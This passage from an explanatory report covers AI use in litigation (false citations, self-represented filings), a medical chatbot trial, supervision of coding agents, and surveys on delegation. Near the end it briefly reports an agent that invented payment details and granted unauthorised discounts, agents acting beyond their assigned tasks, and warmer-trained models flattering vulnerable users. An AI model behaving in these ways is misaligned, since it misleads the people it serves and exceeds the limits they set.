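According to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of federal civil cases for many years, excluding prisoners' cases, but 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The increase was largest in cases that mainly involve telling a story in a standard form, such as consumer credit disputes, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases. People may have judged sensibly where AI would help them, or the pattern may only reflect how few people ever have a patent dispute. The outcomes suggest that the quality of the cases changed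 little.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. About halfway through the fourth, it was 117. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding decisions long after judges write them. His database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026, it held 944 decisions from before 2026 (the total minus the 2026 cases), about a third more. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the current first-quarter figure, although that may grow too.

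### The missing denominator

The database can't show how often lawyers fail to control AI, because nobody knows how many people used it in court filings without trouble. Charlotin states that the database does not track all use of AI in filings, or all false citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American entries with 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one entry per 41,000 cases. But many of those cases involved no AI, and the 955 entries include only errors that somebody caught.

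Estimates of how many filings contain AI-written text would provide a better denominator, but they vary widely. Shah and Levy found such text in 1% of a sample of federal complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-written text in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. It also reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

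Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. False alarms probably don't explain the federal increase, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. If the detector missed some AI text, the true share is higher.

Shah and Levy studied about 4.5 million federal cases over some 21 years, or roughly 210,000 a year. If 18% of a year's complaints contain AI text, that is about 38,000 complaints. Charlotin's database has 1,492 American entries, covering every kind of court over nearly four years. That would be roughly 4% of the one-year federal total.

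So the known failures are few compared with the amount of AI-assisted litigation, even though the share of false citations from GPT-5.1 suggests that unchecked briefs would often contain at least one. Many people may check the citations, or use AI only for drafting and find the cases themselves. Courts may also miss most of the false citations. It is unclear from the court records which explanation accounts for more of the gap.

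*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) provides some direct evidence of careful use, from interviews with public defenders who had learned where AI tools failed and still got some use out of them. They knew that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal databases, often cite real cases that do not support the answer. One defender described reading a cited case and finding that it did not say what the tool claimed. Another asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code and got a wrong answer, but found the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting" it.

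### Medical advice

Patients usually can't check a diagnosis the way a lawyer can look up a doubtful case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford. About 1,300 participants read descriptions of medical problems, then had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some used a language model, while a control group used any source they liked.

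When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models usually named a relevant condition. They were worse at choosing what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Participants who used the same models did no better than the control group at either task.

The models did a different task when tested on their own. They received every relevant fact, and their answers were the final result. A patient using a chatbot has to decide which facts to mention before she knows which ones matter. If she reports a terrible headache but not that it began within seconds, the chatbot may reasonably suggest migraine and miss a possible bleed in the brain. She also has to interpret the reply, which may list several conditions, and decide whether to act on it.

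Suppose a chatbot names the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the important facts. If users supply those facts 60% of the time, and recognise the right suggestion 70% of the time when they see it, only 38% end up with the right answer:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38

This assumes that nobody reaches the right answer any other way. A perfect model would raise the figure only to 42%. A chatbot with the same medical knowledge as now would raise it to 57% if it asked better questions, so that users supplied the facts 90% of the time.

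A chatbot's high score on medical questions doesn't make it safe for people to ask it about their symptoms. The result depends partly on the user, so one person could get much more useful answers than another with the same illness. The retinal software IDx-DR avoids much of this problem because its input comes from a specified camera instead of a patient's account.

The trial's participants worked from written descriptions, and people may describe their own symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened. The trial also used older models, and current ones may ask more useful questions.

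People seem to be cautious about letting AI handle their health. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey ran from April to July 2026, and respondents were less willing to let AI take over tasks in physical health, mental health and professional work than in travel and communication. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians adopted some parts of an AI system's treatment recommendations and rejected or postponed others.

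But keeping the final decision may not protect a patient. The Oxford participants all made the final decision themselves, and those who used the models still did no better than the control group. Someone who would never let AI manage her medication may still ask it whether a pain is serious and stay home because of the answer.

A chatbot's warmth can add to the risk. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research finding that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more inclined to tell people, especially vulnerable people, what they wanted to hear. A user who turns to a chatbot for comfort might therefore get worse advice.

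### What people hand to agents

AI agents carry out tasks as well as giving answers, so their users have to choose which tasks to delegate and how closely to watch. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy used records from the company's own products, where software development was the largest use. More experienced users of its coding agent were more likely to let it work without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often.

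Those two habits can go together. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. An experienced user may let the agent run and step in when she sees it going wrong. This approach works better for programming, where mistakes are often easy to see and reverse, than for sending emails or paying suppliers.

But more interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Experienced users may give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often, and people who had bad results early on may have stopped using it. The data come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that people can supervise its agents. Usage records also leave out tasks that people considered delegating but decided to do themselves.

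Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted more automation if they trusted the system more, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

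Some of these reasons have little to do with what AI does well. A person might write her own birthday messages because she enjoys it, for example. Her limit may hold better than one based on competence, since a better model gives her no reason to change it. But it doesn't protect her on tasks she dislikes, which may be just as risky to delegate.

Those who wanted at least some automation also described how they would like the AI to work. Of the answers the researchers could classify, about 66% asked for help or suggestions and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Others may have taken that right for granted, as the question did not ask about it directly.

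In a survey of 844 work tasks that Wheeler and colleagues cite, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. Some of this caution is underreliance if the experts were right, but it was sensible if they overestimated the agents.

These are all stated preferences, and the experiments on short tasks suggested that people use AI more than they say they would. The survey also measured which tasks people were willing to delegate, but not whether those tasks were safe to delegate. Travel and communication were popular, but booking the wrong flight or sending the wrong message can do damage that is hard to undo.

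A familiar job can also include parts an agent does badly. Wheeler and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent ran a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts it should not have given. A shopkeeper who knew her chatbot was good at answering customers might have expected it to handle discount requests too.

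Choosing a suitable task does not by itself limit what an agent does. In incidents and tests in 2026, agents acted outside the tasks people had given them. If the shopkeeper asks an agent only to tidy her customer list but gives it access to her email and bank account, it can still use both. To prevent that, she would also have to restrict its access.
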